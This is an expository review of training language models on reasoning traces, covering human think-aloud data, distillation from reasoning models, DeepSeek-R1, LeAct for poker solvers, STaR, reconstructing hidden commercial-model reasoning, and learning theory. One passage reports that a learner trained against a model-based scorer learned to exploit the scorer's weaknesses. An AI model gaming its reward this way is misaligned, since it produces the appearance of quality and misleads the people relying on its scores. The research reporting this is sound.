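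*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (2026) is the best evidence so far that such recordings contain information that the actions don't. It describes an automated search for computational models of how people make decisions. When the search used transcripts of people's spoken thoughts as well as their choices, it produced models that predicted behaviour significantly better than those found from choices alone, and that worked differently. This is encouraging for imitation, because a model that predicts an expert's choices is close to a policy. But these models were meant to predict people's behaviour, including their mistakes, while a trainer usually wants a learner that does the task well.

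Speech written by a language model isn't a close substitute for recorded human speech, though it would be cheaper. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compares real students' remarks during tutoring exercises with a model's attempts to continue them. The model's versions were too coherent, verbose and confident. A learner trained on them would get fewer examples of the hesitation that comes with not knowing what to do next.

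### Experts who wrote out their reasoning

*The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (Du, Kisačanin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct comparison between human and machine reasoning. Du and colleagues asked volunteers who had once competed in mathematics, now students, professors and engineers, to solve 50 competition-level problems and document their thinking in detail. The same problems were also solved by QwQ-32B-Preview, a *reasoning model* (a language model trained to write long chains of reasoning before it answers). Du and colleagues then fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter base model, Qwen2.5-32B, on each set of solutions and tested each resulting model on 256 new competition problems. The table gives accuracy for a single attempt and for the most common answer among 64 attempts.

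| Training text | Examples | Single attempt (%) | Majority of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' first version | 50 | 5.5 | 15.2 |
| Volunteers' fourth version | 50 | 4.5 | 13.3 |
| Fourth version, edited by a language model | 50 | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Ordinary language model | 4,953 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Reasoning model | 50 | 19.3 | 33.6 |

The volunteers' solutions averaged about 3,000 tokens, nearly as long as the reasoning model's, so length doesn't explain the gap. The volunteers also revised their solutions, first adding labelled stages, including one for running into an obstacle, then adding a stage for trying special cases, and finally rearranging the steps into the order someone might discover them. None of these revisions improved the learner.

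Du and colleagues suspect that inconsistent style was part of the problem, since several people wrote the solutions and 50 examples are too few to average out their habits. There is some support for this, as the score for a single attempt roughly doubled after a language model edited the solutions to be more uniform.

Another likely cause is that the volunteers wrote rationales rather than traces. Du and colleagues noticed that people usually wrote their solutions after solving the problem, and often stated a conclusion before the steps that supported it. Rearranging the steps afterwards makes the text read like a record of someone solving the problem, but it doesn't restore the false starts. The after-the-fact reports in Russo and colleagues' study had a similar weakness. Du and colleagues' experiment is therefore good evidence against training on experts' write-ups, but it doesn't show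 what would happen if a model were trained on recordings of the same people thinking aloud.

The choice of learner may also have favoured the machine-written text. QwQ and the ordinary language model are from the same Qwen family as the learner, so their text was probably closer to what the learner would have written. This familiarity could explain much of the gap between the volunteers' 5% and the ordinary model's 11.5%, though the ordinary model also supplied about a hundred times as many examples. Familiarity can't explain why QwQ did better than the ordinary model with only 50 examples.

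Phrases typical of reasoning models, such as "but wait", made little difference on their own. When Du and colleagues removed the ten most common ones from QwQ's solutions, the score fell only from 19.3% to 18.7%. When they had a language model insert self-checks into the ordinary solutions, or splice in a failed attempt, the scores stayed between 11% and 12.4%. This counts against a conjecture, repeated in *o1 a technical primer*, that OpenAI may have trained o1, its first reasoning model, on wrong attempts joined to a correct one with a remark such as "wait, that's wrong". Such text would contain a correction without any reasoning that led to it.

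### Copying a stronger model's reasoning

Most training on verbal reasoning now uses a language model as the expert. *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training* (2026) describes the usual method. Each training example consists of a question, an answer and a trace that a large reasoning model wrote, and a smaller model learns to produce the trace and the answer. Well-known collections of such traces include s1K, OpenThoughts, Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos.

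These collections vary widely in size. LIMO has about 800 examples and s1K has 1,000, while one that Du and colleagues describe has 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 problems. Even small collections can be effective. Du and colleagues report that the model trained on s1K beat an early version of o1 by up to 27% on competition mathematics. In their own experiments, training on 20 of QwQ's traces raised the 32-billion-parameter learner's score to 17.1%, compared with 11.7% for a 72-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics.

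Because twenty examples can't teach much mathematics, Du and colleagues conclude that the traces prompt the base model to use abilities it already has in a more exploratory way. Their other experiments fit this explanation. Traces that ended in a wrong answer worked as well as correct ones (21.2% and 19.3%). Five solutions to each of ten problems worked as well as one solution to each of 50, and the difficulty of the problems made little difference. Using traces of about 6,000 tokens instead of about 2,400 raised single-attempt accuracy from 19.7% to 23.3%.

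This kind of learning differs from that in the maze experiments, where Yang and colleagues' network had to learn how to search from its training data. Pretraining has already exposed a language model to a great deal of reasoning. A trainer who starts with an untrained network can't expect 20 traces to be enough. Pretraining doesn't guarantee success either, since training on QwQ's traces didn't clearly improve Qwen models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

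The alternative is to let the learner find its own reasoning by *reinforcement learning*, in which it makes many attempts and training makes the successful ones more likely. The Chinese company DeepSeek compared the two methods on the Qwen2.5-32B base model, using the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, as the test. Reinforcement learning alone reached 47.0%, while fine-tuning on traces from DeepSeek-R1, the company's much larger reasoning model, reached 72.6%. Others have since exceeded 47.0% with reinforcement learning on the same base model. But if a strong reasoning model is available, training a small model to copy it usually takes less compute, because the strong model's developer has already done the search for good reasoning.

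Training on answers alone can fail even with many more examples. In *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026), researchers tried to train an open model on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles in which the solver must work out how one coloured grid becomes another. Their first attempt used 37,201 examples with only the final grid as the target. After 21 hours of training, the model had learned nothing that carried over to new puzzles. The researchers concluded that the training text must keep the reasoning and that the prompt must exactly match the one in use. They had also switched off the model's usual reasoning for this attempt, so the failure may have come partly from removing something the model relied on.

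### When the learner can already reason

A stronger expert does not always provide better training data. *Hint Tuning* (2026) reports that models that could already reason did markedly better after training on their own traces than on DeepSeek-R1's. The stronger model's traces differ in notation, level of abstraction and step size, so the learner has to adopt a new style while it improves. Sin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they placed explanations after the answer. In DeepSeek's comparison, by contrast, the learner was a base model with no established way of reasoning to disrupt.

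More examples may not help such learners much. In one *Hint Tuning* comparison, a seven-billion-parameter model scored 50.0% on the AIME after training on 200 examples and 46.7% after 800. The competition has 30 problems a year, so the difference is about one problem. Training on the larger set did, however, shorten the model's responses from an average of about 16,400 tokens to 11,200.

Collecting traces from the learner itself also biases the training data towards easy problems. In the ARC-AGI-2 project, the researchers sampled many attempts from the base model and kept those that gave the right answer. They found a correct trace of at most 16,000 tokens for 619 of 935 training puzzles, but for only 4 of 113 evaluation puzzles. Checking the answer removed most of the bad reasoning. A language model reviewed all 1,144 traces selected in this round and the next and rejected only 16, mainly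 for contradictions or drifting off the task.

Learners copy the style of a trace as well as its substance. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) compares imitation and reinforcement learning on 80 physics problems, with 100 attempts at each. After imitation, average response length rose from 7,148 tokens to 8,361. Most of the increase was in wrong attempts, which grew from 9,406 tokens to 12,477, and the researchers attribute it to wordy demonstrations. After reinforcement learning, average length hardly changed, but the model backtracked more on problems it could solve and less on those it couldn't. Longer reasoning after imitation therefore doesn't necessarily mean deeper reasoning.

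### Does copying people limit the learner?

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) argues that imitating human reasoning limits a learner to the level of its examples and keeps it from finding better methods that people don't use. *Quiet-STaR* (2024), which describes training a language model on reasoning it generates itself, objects that human reasoning is expensive to collect, unlike the model's own, and offers no clear way to solve problems too hard for the people who wrote it.

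Giambattista Parascandolo of OpenAI said in *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a public talk about o1, that useful records of thought are hard to find because people rarely write down their inner monologue. OpenAI addressed this by having the model develop its own reasoning through reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that the answers people do write often leave out the checking and reflection a learner needs.

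Better recordings might help if the problem is missing steps, but they won't remove a limit set by human ability. Du and colleagues' results point to missing steps. The volunteers were experienced at problems of this kind, but the learner trained on their solutions got only about 5% right. It performed far below its experts, so their ability can't have been what held it back.

According to *o1 – What is Going On?*, a video commentary from the week after the launch, OpenAI went further and said that training on thousands of human examples of reasoning worked but scaled poorly, and that o1 did better with reasoning it had generated itself. OpenAI didn't publish scores for this comparison. *o1 a technical primer* quotes Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, as saying that the team was planning how to teach skills such as backtracking when the model began "figuring [it] out on its own".

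DeepSeek published much more detail about a similar experiment. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a pretrained base model without further demonstrations, rewarding it for correct final answers and for using the right format. The model's accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% with a majority vote over 16 attempts, well above the average human competitor. During training, it also began to check its work and try other approaches without being explicitly taught to.

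But R1-Zero did have human reasoning to draw on. DeepSeek says that the base model had seen many examples of reasoning because its pretraining data contained a great deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models. Pretraining on such text is itself imitation on a very large scale. The experiment shows that a model with this background can improve a great deal without further demonstrations, but not that it could have learned to reason without any.

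### Demonstrations as a starting point

DeepSeek returned to demonstrations for the finished model. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, the company first fine-tuned the base model on several thousand examples in a conversational style, a stage it calls a *cold start*, and then applied reinforcement learning. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, DeepSeek next collected the best of the model's own responses, combined them with other material into a set of about 800,000 examples, and fine-tuned the model on these before a final round of reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy (in per cent) for R1-Zero and after each stage of R1's training.

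| Test | R1-Zero | Cold start | First reinforcement stage | Second fine-tuning | Finished R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 (mathematics) | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |

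The table partly supports each side of the dispute. R1-Zero beat the finished model on one of the mathematics competitions and on graduate science, as DeepSeek's argument about human limits would predict. The finished model was much better at programming and following instructions, and the two were about equal on the AIME. But the models differed in too many ways to isolate the effect of the demonstrations. For example, the finished model was also rewarded in training for sticking to one language, which DeepSeek found slightly reduced performance.

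The cold start raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6% to 59.0%. R1-Zero reached 77.9% after 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, so several thousand demonstrations produced about 70% of that improvement. Reinforcement learning may have contributed indirectly to this gain, because DeepSeek used reasoning that R1-Zero had discovered to train other models.

Demonstrations also help reinforcement learning to get started, as DeepSeek's training rule makes clear. For each question, the model makes 16 attempts, and attempt i receives a reward r. The rule then computes how much better that attempt was than the others:

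$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}.$$

Training makes an attempt more likely if its A is positive and less likely if its A is negative. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and one attempt in 16 is right, that attempt has an A of about 3.9 and each of the others has an A of about −0.26. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt is better than the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

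If a model answers a question correctly 15.6% of the time, at least one of 16 attempts will be correct 93% of the time. If its success rate is one in a thousand, only 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will include a correct answer, and almost all the computation is wasted. Demonstrations that raise the success rate to just 5% increase that figure to 56%. They don't need to be very good to be useful, because reinforcement learling can improve on them later. For the same reason, the learner may also surpass the experts. Searchformer surpassed its expert in a similar way.

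*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) suggests another advantage. A reward for the final answer does not directly assess the reasoning before it. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on demonstrations, its traces became more likely to contain concrete intermediate steps and explicit calculations. A language model judged the traces and may have been responding partly to style, but a person can at least check explicit steps.

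Reinforcement learning also needs a reliable way to score each attempt. A program can check a number or run code, but it can't easily measure how good an essay is. DeepSeek found that when a model supplied the score, too much training taught the learner to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. For tasks without a reliable score, the company had people create examples and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

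## Reconstructing the reasoning of an expert that left none

All the methods so far need some record of how the expert reached its action. Many strong experts, such as poker solvers, are *silent*, meaning that they supply actions but no reasoning. The usual algorithm for poker solvers, counterfactual regret minimisation, plays the game against itself many times and keeps shifting probability towards the actions that would have done better. It produces a table with a probability for every action in every situation, and the solver plays only by looking up this table. Even with a log of the millions of small adjustments behind one entry, a learner wouldn't understand why the solver folds a particular hand.

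A robot controller trained by reinforcement learning also leaves no reasoning to record, because it turns sensor readings into motor commands in one pass through a network. People can think aloud, but most recordings of them at work contain only their screens and clicks.

Commercial language models write out their reasoning, but the companies that run them withhold it. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page for software developers, states, "No display setting returns the raw chain of thought." Developers can request a summary written by a different model, and the company's newer models return no thinking text by default. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same policy, with an optional summary and no access to the raw reasoning.

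### Reasoning as a hidden variable

Since nobody observed the reasoning, a trainer can treat it as a hidden variable z. The learner writes some reasoning and then acts on it, so its overall probability of an action adds up every line of reasoning that could lead there:

$$p(a \mid s) = \sum_z p(z \mid s)\, p(a \mid s, z).$$

Suppose a poker learner reasons about a hand in one of two ways. With probability 0.3, it writes that the opponent's bet suggests strong cards, and then folds 90% of the time. With probability 0.7, it writes that the opponent is probably bluffing, and then folds 10% of the time. It therefore folds with probability 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.34. If the expert folds, the first line of reasoning accounts for 0.27 of that 0.34, so training should make it more common. The trainer has to infer the reasoning z from the action here, whereas in procedure cloning the trainer already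 knows z and can train on it directly.

With real text the sum has too many terms to compute, so the trainer has to work with samples. The trainer can let the learner reason without help and keep the attempts that end in the expert's action, but a weak learner may rarely reach that action. It is quicker to show the learner the action and ask it to explain why the action is right.

A fluent model asked to explain an expert's action can justify almost any action. Its explanation only has to sound consistent with an action it has already seen, so it is a rationale rather than a record of the reasoning that led to the action. The learner will have to write its reasoning before it knows the action, so an explanation that assumes the action gives it nothing to imitate.

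### LeAct, step by step

In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that proposed procedure cloning, address this by checking whether each explanation helps the learner predict the expert's action. Their learner is Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model, and most of their experts are poker solvers.

First, the learner sees the situation and a rough description of the solver's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls", and writes eight explanations of why that strategy is best. The description leaves out the exact probabilities so that the learner can't copy them.

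Next, the learner's own predictions supply a score for each explanation:

$$\Delta(z) = \log p(a \mid s, z) - \log p(a \mid s).$$

The first term is the learner's log-probability for the expert's action given the explanation. The second is its log-probability without it, estimated from four attempts in which the learner generates its own reasoning. If an explanation raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the score is ln 3, or +1.10, and the explanation is a candidate for training. If the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score is −0.69 and the explanation is dropped. When the solver mixes several actions, the score is an average over them.

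The trainer then keeps the two explanations with the highest positive scores and retrains the learner to write them, followed by the solver's full set of action probabilities. It also trains the learner on them for the first step, explaining a known action. The improved learner starts the next round, and the process runs for up to three rounds.

The score leaves something out. In theory, the weight of each explanation in training should be proportional to

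$$\frac{p(a \mid s, z)}{p(a \mid s)} \times \frac{p(z \mid s)}{q(z \mid s, a)},$$

where q is the probability that the learner writes the explanation when it has seen the action. The first fraction is the score in another form (it equals e to the power Δ). The second is small for explanations that the learner would hardly ever write without knowing the action. LeAct drops the second fraction because it is difficult to compute.

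This can change the ranking. Suppose one explanation triples the probability of the action, but the learner is ten times less likely to write it without having seen the action. Its full weight is 3 × 0.1, or 0.3. Another explanation doubles the probability of the action, and the learner is equally likely to write it either way, so its full weight is 2. LeAct ranks the first explanation higher, even though its full weight is lower.

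Yang, Shi and colleagues argue that the missing fraction usually varies little among explanations of the same action. Their checks gave mixed results. In one variant of the training, 93.6% of the explanations restated the solver's probabilities, even though the prompt had described them only in words. But in two of the poker games, explanations that didn't quote exact probabilities had higher positive scores on average than those that did, so quoting does not seem to raise the score.

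### Results on unseen problems

The main comparison is with *expert iteration*, in which the learner reasons without seeing the expert's action and then trains on its most successful attempts. Both methods started from the same model. A third learner cloned the solver's probabilities without reasoning.

One test used Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, with a 40-card deck. The learners trained on hands with five card ranks (2, 4, 6, 8 and 10) and then played hands with five others (3, 5, 7, 9 and jack). A second test used Flop Hold'em, which has about a billion possible situations. For both games, the table shows the divergence between the learner's action probabilities and the solver's, where 0 is a perfect match. The last column shows the share of cubes that a simulated robot arm placed correctly in a stacking task.

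| Learner | Unseen card ranks | Unseen Flop Hold'em situations | Unseen cube tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.462 | 0.0321 | 48.2 |
| Cloning without reasoning | 2.110 | 0.0145 | 39.8 |
| Expert iteration | 2.071 | 0.0053 | 43.6 |
| LeAct | 0.716 | 0.0019 | 57.8 |

LeAct's lead on unseen card ranks is the best evidence that the reasoning helps generalisation, because the learner could not have memorised those hands. Its divergence of 0.716 is still large, and the researchers describe the result more as avoiding a catastrophic failure than as clean transfer.

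The trained learners also played 50,000 hands of Flop Hold'em against each other. LeAct beat plain cloning by 60 ± 13 thousandths of a big blind (the larger compulsory bet) per hand, and expert iteration by 62 ± 28. Matching the solver's probabilities more closely didn't always mean winning more, since expert iteration matched them more closely than plain cloning did but lost to it by 41 ± 31.

The cube-stacking result is harder to interpret. The experts were three commercial language models, and the 20 unseen tasks were the ones none of them had solved. On the 26 tasks with a successful demonstration, LeAct placed 35% of the cubes in an average attempt, while the starting model placed 54%. LeAct did better only when the researchers counted the best of 64 attempts at each task (89% against 82%). It is odd for a learner to do better on the harder tasks than on the easier ones, and the paper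 doesn't reconcile the two results.

### The explanations or the training target?

LeAct differs from expert iteration in two ways. It selects explanations written with the action already known, and it trains on the solver's action probabilities, whereas expert iteration normally trains on the learner's own. The researchers tested all four combinations of these choices in 40-card Leduc. The table shows *exploitability*, or how much a perfect opponent could gain against the learner. Lower is better, and the starting model scored 1.67.

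| Method | Solver's probabilities as target | Learner's own probabilities as target |
|---|---|---|
| LeAct | 0.16 | 1.06 |
| Expert iteration | 1.03 | 0.44 |

LeAct clearly beats expert iteration when trained on the solver's probabilities, but clearly loses to it without them. Yang, Shi and colleagues attribute the gap to the scoring of explanations rather than the training target. Their table doesn't support that, since changing only the target makes LeAct more than six times worse. The scoring and the target seem to work only in combination. In Flop Hold'em, both methods trained on the solver's probabilities, according to an appendix. That choice hurt expert iteration in Leduc, so the Flop Hold'em comparison may have been unfair to it.

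The results on the cube tasks were more consistent. The starting model solved 15 of 46 tasks at least once in 64 attempts. LeAct solved 21 when trained on the experts' actions and 14 when trained on its own actions, while expert iteration solved 10 and 2, respectively.

Another experiment tested the scoring more directly by training two learners on explanations from the same pool. One learner trained on the highest-scoring explanation for each situation, and the other on a random one. The first did better, so the score does help select useful explanations.

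### Help from a stronger model and from the solver

The paper presents LeAct as a way to get reasoning without a human annotator or a stronger language model. But the eight-billion-parameter learner couldn't initially write useful explanations of these games, so the researchers first trained it on examples written by frontier models. They used 2,800 examples for 40-card Leduc and about 49,000 for a dice game, enough to cover every situation in that game twice. Expert iteration started with the same training, so the comparison between the two methods is fair. Still, some of what the learner knows about explaining poker came from stronger models, and the experiments don't show how LeAct would do without that training.

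Many of the paper's lowest error figures also come from giving the learner eight attempts at each situation and keeping the one closest to the solver's answer. This isn't possible in normal use because it requires the solver, and anyone who has the solver doesn't need the learner. All the poker figures given here are for single attempts.

In small games, reasoning may be unnecessary. In a 12-card version of Leduc with 4,032 situations, the network could memorise the solver's table, and plain cloning had an exploitability of 0.003, compared with 0.016 for LeAct. In the 40-card version, the difference was too small to tell which was better. With 52 cards and about 80,000 situations, cloning's exploitability rose to 0.498 and LeAct's only to 0.092. Size doesn't fully explain cloning's failures, since it also failed in a three-player version with fewer than 14,000 situations.

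LeAct takes more compute to train than expert iteration, although the paper describes the two as essentially the same in this respect. The paper estimates that a round of LeAct on 40-card Leduc takes 36 GPU-hours for writing, scoring and training, while a round of expert iteration takes 10. In Flop Hold'em the figures are 60 and 26. The researchers also trained each version only once and reported its best round, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better.

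### Giving the learner the answer as a hint

LeAct builds on an older method for questions with known answers. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) had a language model write reasoning and an answer for each training question, then trained it on the reasoning that led to correct answers. The trained model then repeated the process. This stalls when the model can't solve any of the remaining questions, so they added a step called *rationalisation*. For each question the model got wrong, they showed it the correct answer, asked for reasoning that led there, and trained it on that reasoning as if it had never seen the hint.

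The table shows accuracy (in per cent) for GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters.

| Training | Common-sense questions | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without rationalisation | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with rationalisation | 72.5 | 10.7 |

Most of the improvement came from reasoning the model wrote without a hint. Rationalisation added 3.7 points on common-sense questions and almost nothing in mathematics, where it supplied only 0.5% of the training questions. It was more useful for adding long numbers, where it let the model learn several lengths at once instead of having to master each length before making progress on the next.

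STaR checks only whether the reasoning ends in the right answer. This is a weak test for rationalised examples, because the prompt already contains the answer, and for multiple-choice questions, because a random guess among five options is right 20% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling more varied attempts made the model worse, because more of the correct answers then came from bad reasoning. They expected yes-or-no questions to be harder still and left filtering out bad reasoning as an open problem. LeAct's graded score is one response to this problem. It also works in poker, where the best strategy is often a mixture of actions and no single answer is correct.

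### The thinking behind published text

The same idea applies to writing, with the author as the expert and the next passage as the action. A finished article rarely includes the thinking that produced it. In *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini read mathematical web pages and insert the missing background and reasoning before each passage. They then continued training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on the expanded pages. The model scored 25.4% on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 5.7% after training on the original pages.

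Part of that gain probably comes from training on clear text written by a stronger model. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the pages in a step-by-step style instead of adding thoughts to them, the score rose to 19.4%, about 70% of the full improvement. The inserted thoughts account for the other six points.

Ruan and colleagues also had the small model write the thoughts itself after brief initial training. It wrote several candidates for each passage, and the selection favoured candidates that made the passage easier to predict without being too unlikely themselves. This selection accounts for the fraction that LeAct drops. The model kept improving for at least three rounds, and results improved with more candidates per passage, up to at least four.

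### Adding reasoning to recorded clicks

Recordings of people using computers are easy to collect but hard to learn from. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing 22,625 tasks on their own computers, averaging 18.6 steps each. When they trained a model on the screenshots and actions alone, it completed only 4.4% of the tasks in OSWorld, a standard test of computer use.

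They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write an inner monologue for every step. They gave it the person's action, the earlier steps, the goal, and a screenshot with a red marker where the person had clicked. Each monologue describes the screen, then reflects on progress and plans what to do next. A separate check compared the screenshots before and after each action to find mistakes and redundant actions. They didn't train on those steps, but the monologue for later steps could point out a mistake and correct it. Their largest model completed 45.0% of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld. The final method also used several past screenshots and a broader mix of training text, so the two scores don't isolate the effect of the reasoning.

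These monologues are rationales, and nobody knows how often they match what the person was thinking. The red marker also gives the writer information that the learner won't have. The check looks for errors and inconsistencies but, unlike LeAct, doesn't measure whether the text helps the learner predict the click.

A screenshot can reveal the action the learner is supposed to predict. At the moment of a click, the pointer is already on the button, so a learner could do well in training by clicking wherever the pointer is. A driving model makes the same mistake if it learns to brake whenever the dashboard's brake light is on. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by using a screenshot from before the mouse began to move.

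### Subgoals found in the demonstrations

Reconstructed reasoning can be a chain of subgoals instead of text. In *Chain-of-Thought Predictive Control*, Jia, Thumuluri and colleagues (2024) divided demonstrations of robot manipulation into segments, without human labelling, by grouping actions that were close in time and had similar functions. They used the robot's observation at the end of each segment as a subgoal, and trained the learner to predict the chain of subgoals along with its actions. The learner consistently outperformed strong earlier methods on difficult manipulation tasks, even though the demonstrations were imperfect.

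This approach avoids invented explanations, because every subgoal is a situation that occurred in the demonstration. It also needs no language model. But the expert may never have aimed for those subgoals, which is also true of stages that an annotator marks afterwards.

### Models that hide their reasoning

Several groups in 2026 tried to reconstruct the hidden reasoning of commercial models from their visible answers. In *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026) studied this as a security problem and found that hiding a model's reasoning doesn't fully prevent others from copying its abilities. In mathematics and science, small models trained on reconstructed traces did much better than those trained on answers alone or on answers with summaries. The benefit was weaker and less consistent in programming. In a test with an open model whose real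 traces were available, training on reconstructed traces usually gave slightly worse results than training on the real ones.

Simply asking a language model to fill in the reasoning worked poorly. Its traces were about 1,000 tokens long, compared with about 6,100 for the real ones, and had little overlap with them. Only a model trained on examples of real reasoning produced traces that came close.

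Style may matter as much as content. Wang (2026), in *TraceForge*, kept a commercial model's answers fixed and varied only the reasoning written to go with them. A student trained on reasoning in the style of its own model family scored 59% on a programming test, while one trained on traces made with Zhang and colleagues' method scored 4%. Wang also reports that reasoning in the familiar style beat the teacher's real reasoning, 68% to 65%, but that difference is too small to trust. Each condition had only one training run, and in the run with the teacher's real reasoning, the score on the same test went from 66% to 34% and back to 65% as training continued. The paper also has only one author and promotes a data service. The gap between 59% and 4% is harder to dismiss, and it fits the finding in *Hint Tuning* that models learn best from reasoning in a style they already use.

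A student's success doesn't prove that the reconstruction is accurate, so *RECAST* (2026) treats a reconstructed trace only as a proxy for the hidden one. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation*, tested accuracy separately, using five families of open models whose real traces they could check. They reconstructed a model's reasoning twice, once from its own response and once from another model's response to the same problem with the same final answer. A judge model then picked the reconstruction closer to the real trace. Counting ties as half, it picked the one based on the model's own response in 57% to 65% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. A visible response therefore carries some information about the reasoning behind it, but the judge also compared phrasing and notation, so part of this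 small advantage may come from the model's writing style.

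## Estimating how many demonstrations the reasoning saves

Recorded reasoning made a large difference in the mazes and little or none in some other tasks. Learning theory relates the saving in demonstrations to how quickly the traces show that a rule is wrong. Researchers can calculate this saving only for toy problems, but the calculations show why it can range from nothing to several hundredfold.

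### Candidate rules, error and confidence

The theory treats learning as a choice from a fixed set H of candidate rules, each of which gives an answer to every possible problem. For a neural network, each setting of the weights is a candidate. In the simplest case, one candidate is the expert's own rule, and the learner picks any candidate that agrees with every demonstration.

The trainer sets a *target error* ε, the share of new problems that the learner may get wrong, and a *failure probability* δ, the chance that an unlucky set of demonstrations leaves the learner with a rule that exceeds the target error. With both at 0.05, the trainer wants a 95% chance of a rule that is right on at least 95% of new problems. The guarantees below apply only to new problems from the same source as the training problems, so they don't cover larger mazes or rearranged objects.

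The number of demonstrations needed also depends on how many candidates there are. Some sets are infinite, such as all rules of the form "answer yes if the number is at least c". For these, theorists use the *VC dimension* (named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis), which is the largest number of problems on which the candidates can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. The cut-off rules have a VC dimension of 1. They can give either answer for any single number, but no cut-off gives yes for 3 and no for 5. Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, review the standard result that a learner trained on answers alone needs a number of demonstrations proportional to

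$$\frac{d + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where d is the VC dimension.

### Why traces need their own analysis

*End-to-end supervision* means training on problems and final answers only. *Chain-of-thought supervision* adds the expert's reasoning traces. In both cases, the test counts only wrong final answers, so a learner trained on traces has to match them in training but isn't tested on them. The standard result assumes that training and testing use the same measure of error, which isn't true of chain-of-thought supervision.

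Consider rules that extend a string of bits. To write the next bit, a rule multiplies each of the last two bits by a weight and adds the results. It writes 1 if the total is at least zero and 0 otherwise. After 16 new bits, the last one is the answer. Rule A has a weight of −1 on the latest bit and +1 on the bit before it. Rule B has −1 on both. Starting from the string 10, they write:

```
Rule A:  1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0
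Rule B:  0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 0
```

Both answers are 0, so a demonstration with only the answer can't distinguish the rules. The traces differ from the first bit.

Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, avoid the mismatch by bounding how often a rule fails to reproduce the whole trace. A rule that reproduces the trace also gets the answer right, so wrong answers are no more common than wrong traces. But for a finite set of candidates, this argument gives the same number of demonstrations with or without traces, whatever the traces contain. It doesn't use the fact that a rule with a few wrong answers may produce many wrong traces.

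### Chain-of-thought information

Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, built their analysis on that fact. For a candidate h, they take the probability that h gives the same trace and the same answer as the expert on a random problem, and define

$$\mathcal{I}(h) = -\ln \Pr\big[h \text{ matches the expert's trace and answer}\big].$$

A candidate that always matches has a value of 0, and one that matches half the time has a value of 0.69. The *chain-of-thought information* at error ε, written I(ε), is the smallest value among all candidates that give the wrong answer on more than ε of problems. A smaller I(ε) means that the most closely matching of these candidates is harder to rule out.

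The bound on the number of demonstrations follows in a few steps. Take any candidate that gives the wrong answer on more than ε of problems. It matches one random demonstration with probability at most e^(−I(ε)). The demonstrations are independent, so it matches all m of them with probability at most e^(−m I(ε)). There are at most |H| such candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |H| e^(−m I(ε)). This is no more than δ if

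$$m \ge \frac{\ln|H| + \ln(1/\delta)}{\mathcal{I}(\varepsilon)}.$$

The same argument applies to answers alone, with ε in place of I(ε). Altabaa and colleagues prove that I(ε) is never smaller than ε, so when one of the candidates is the expert's rule, traces never increase the number of demonstrations this argument requires. The ratio I(ε)/ε estimates how many answer-only demonstrations one traced demonstration can replace.

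### A worked example

Altabaa and colleagues calculated the information for rules like A and B, but with each new bit depending on the last eight. Each of the eight weights is −1, 0 or 1, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 candidates. The trace is again 16 bits long. For the rule they used as the expert, any candidate that ever gave a wrong answer did so on at least about 5% of problems. The information was about 0.32. With δ = 0.05, the bounds are

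$$\frac{\ln 6561 + \ln 20}{0.32} = \frac{8.79 + 3.00}{0.32} \approx 37 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{8.79 + 3.00}{0.05} \approx 236.$$

So 37 demonstrations with traces are enough, compared with 236 without. In both cases, the learner has a 95% chance of learning a rule that is never wrong, because no candidate has an error rate between zero and 5%.

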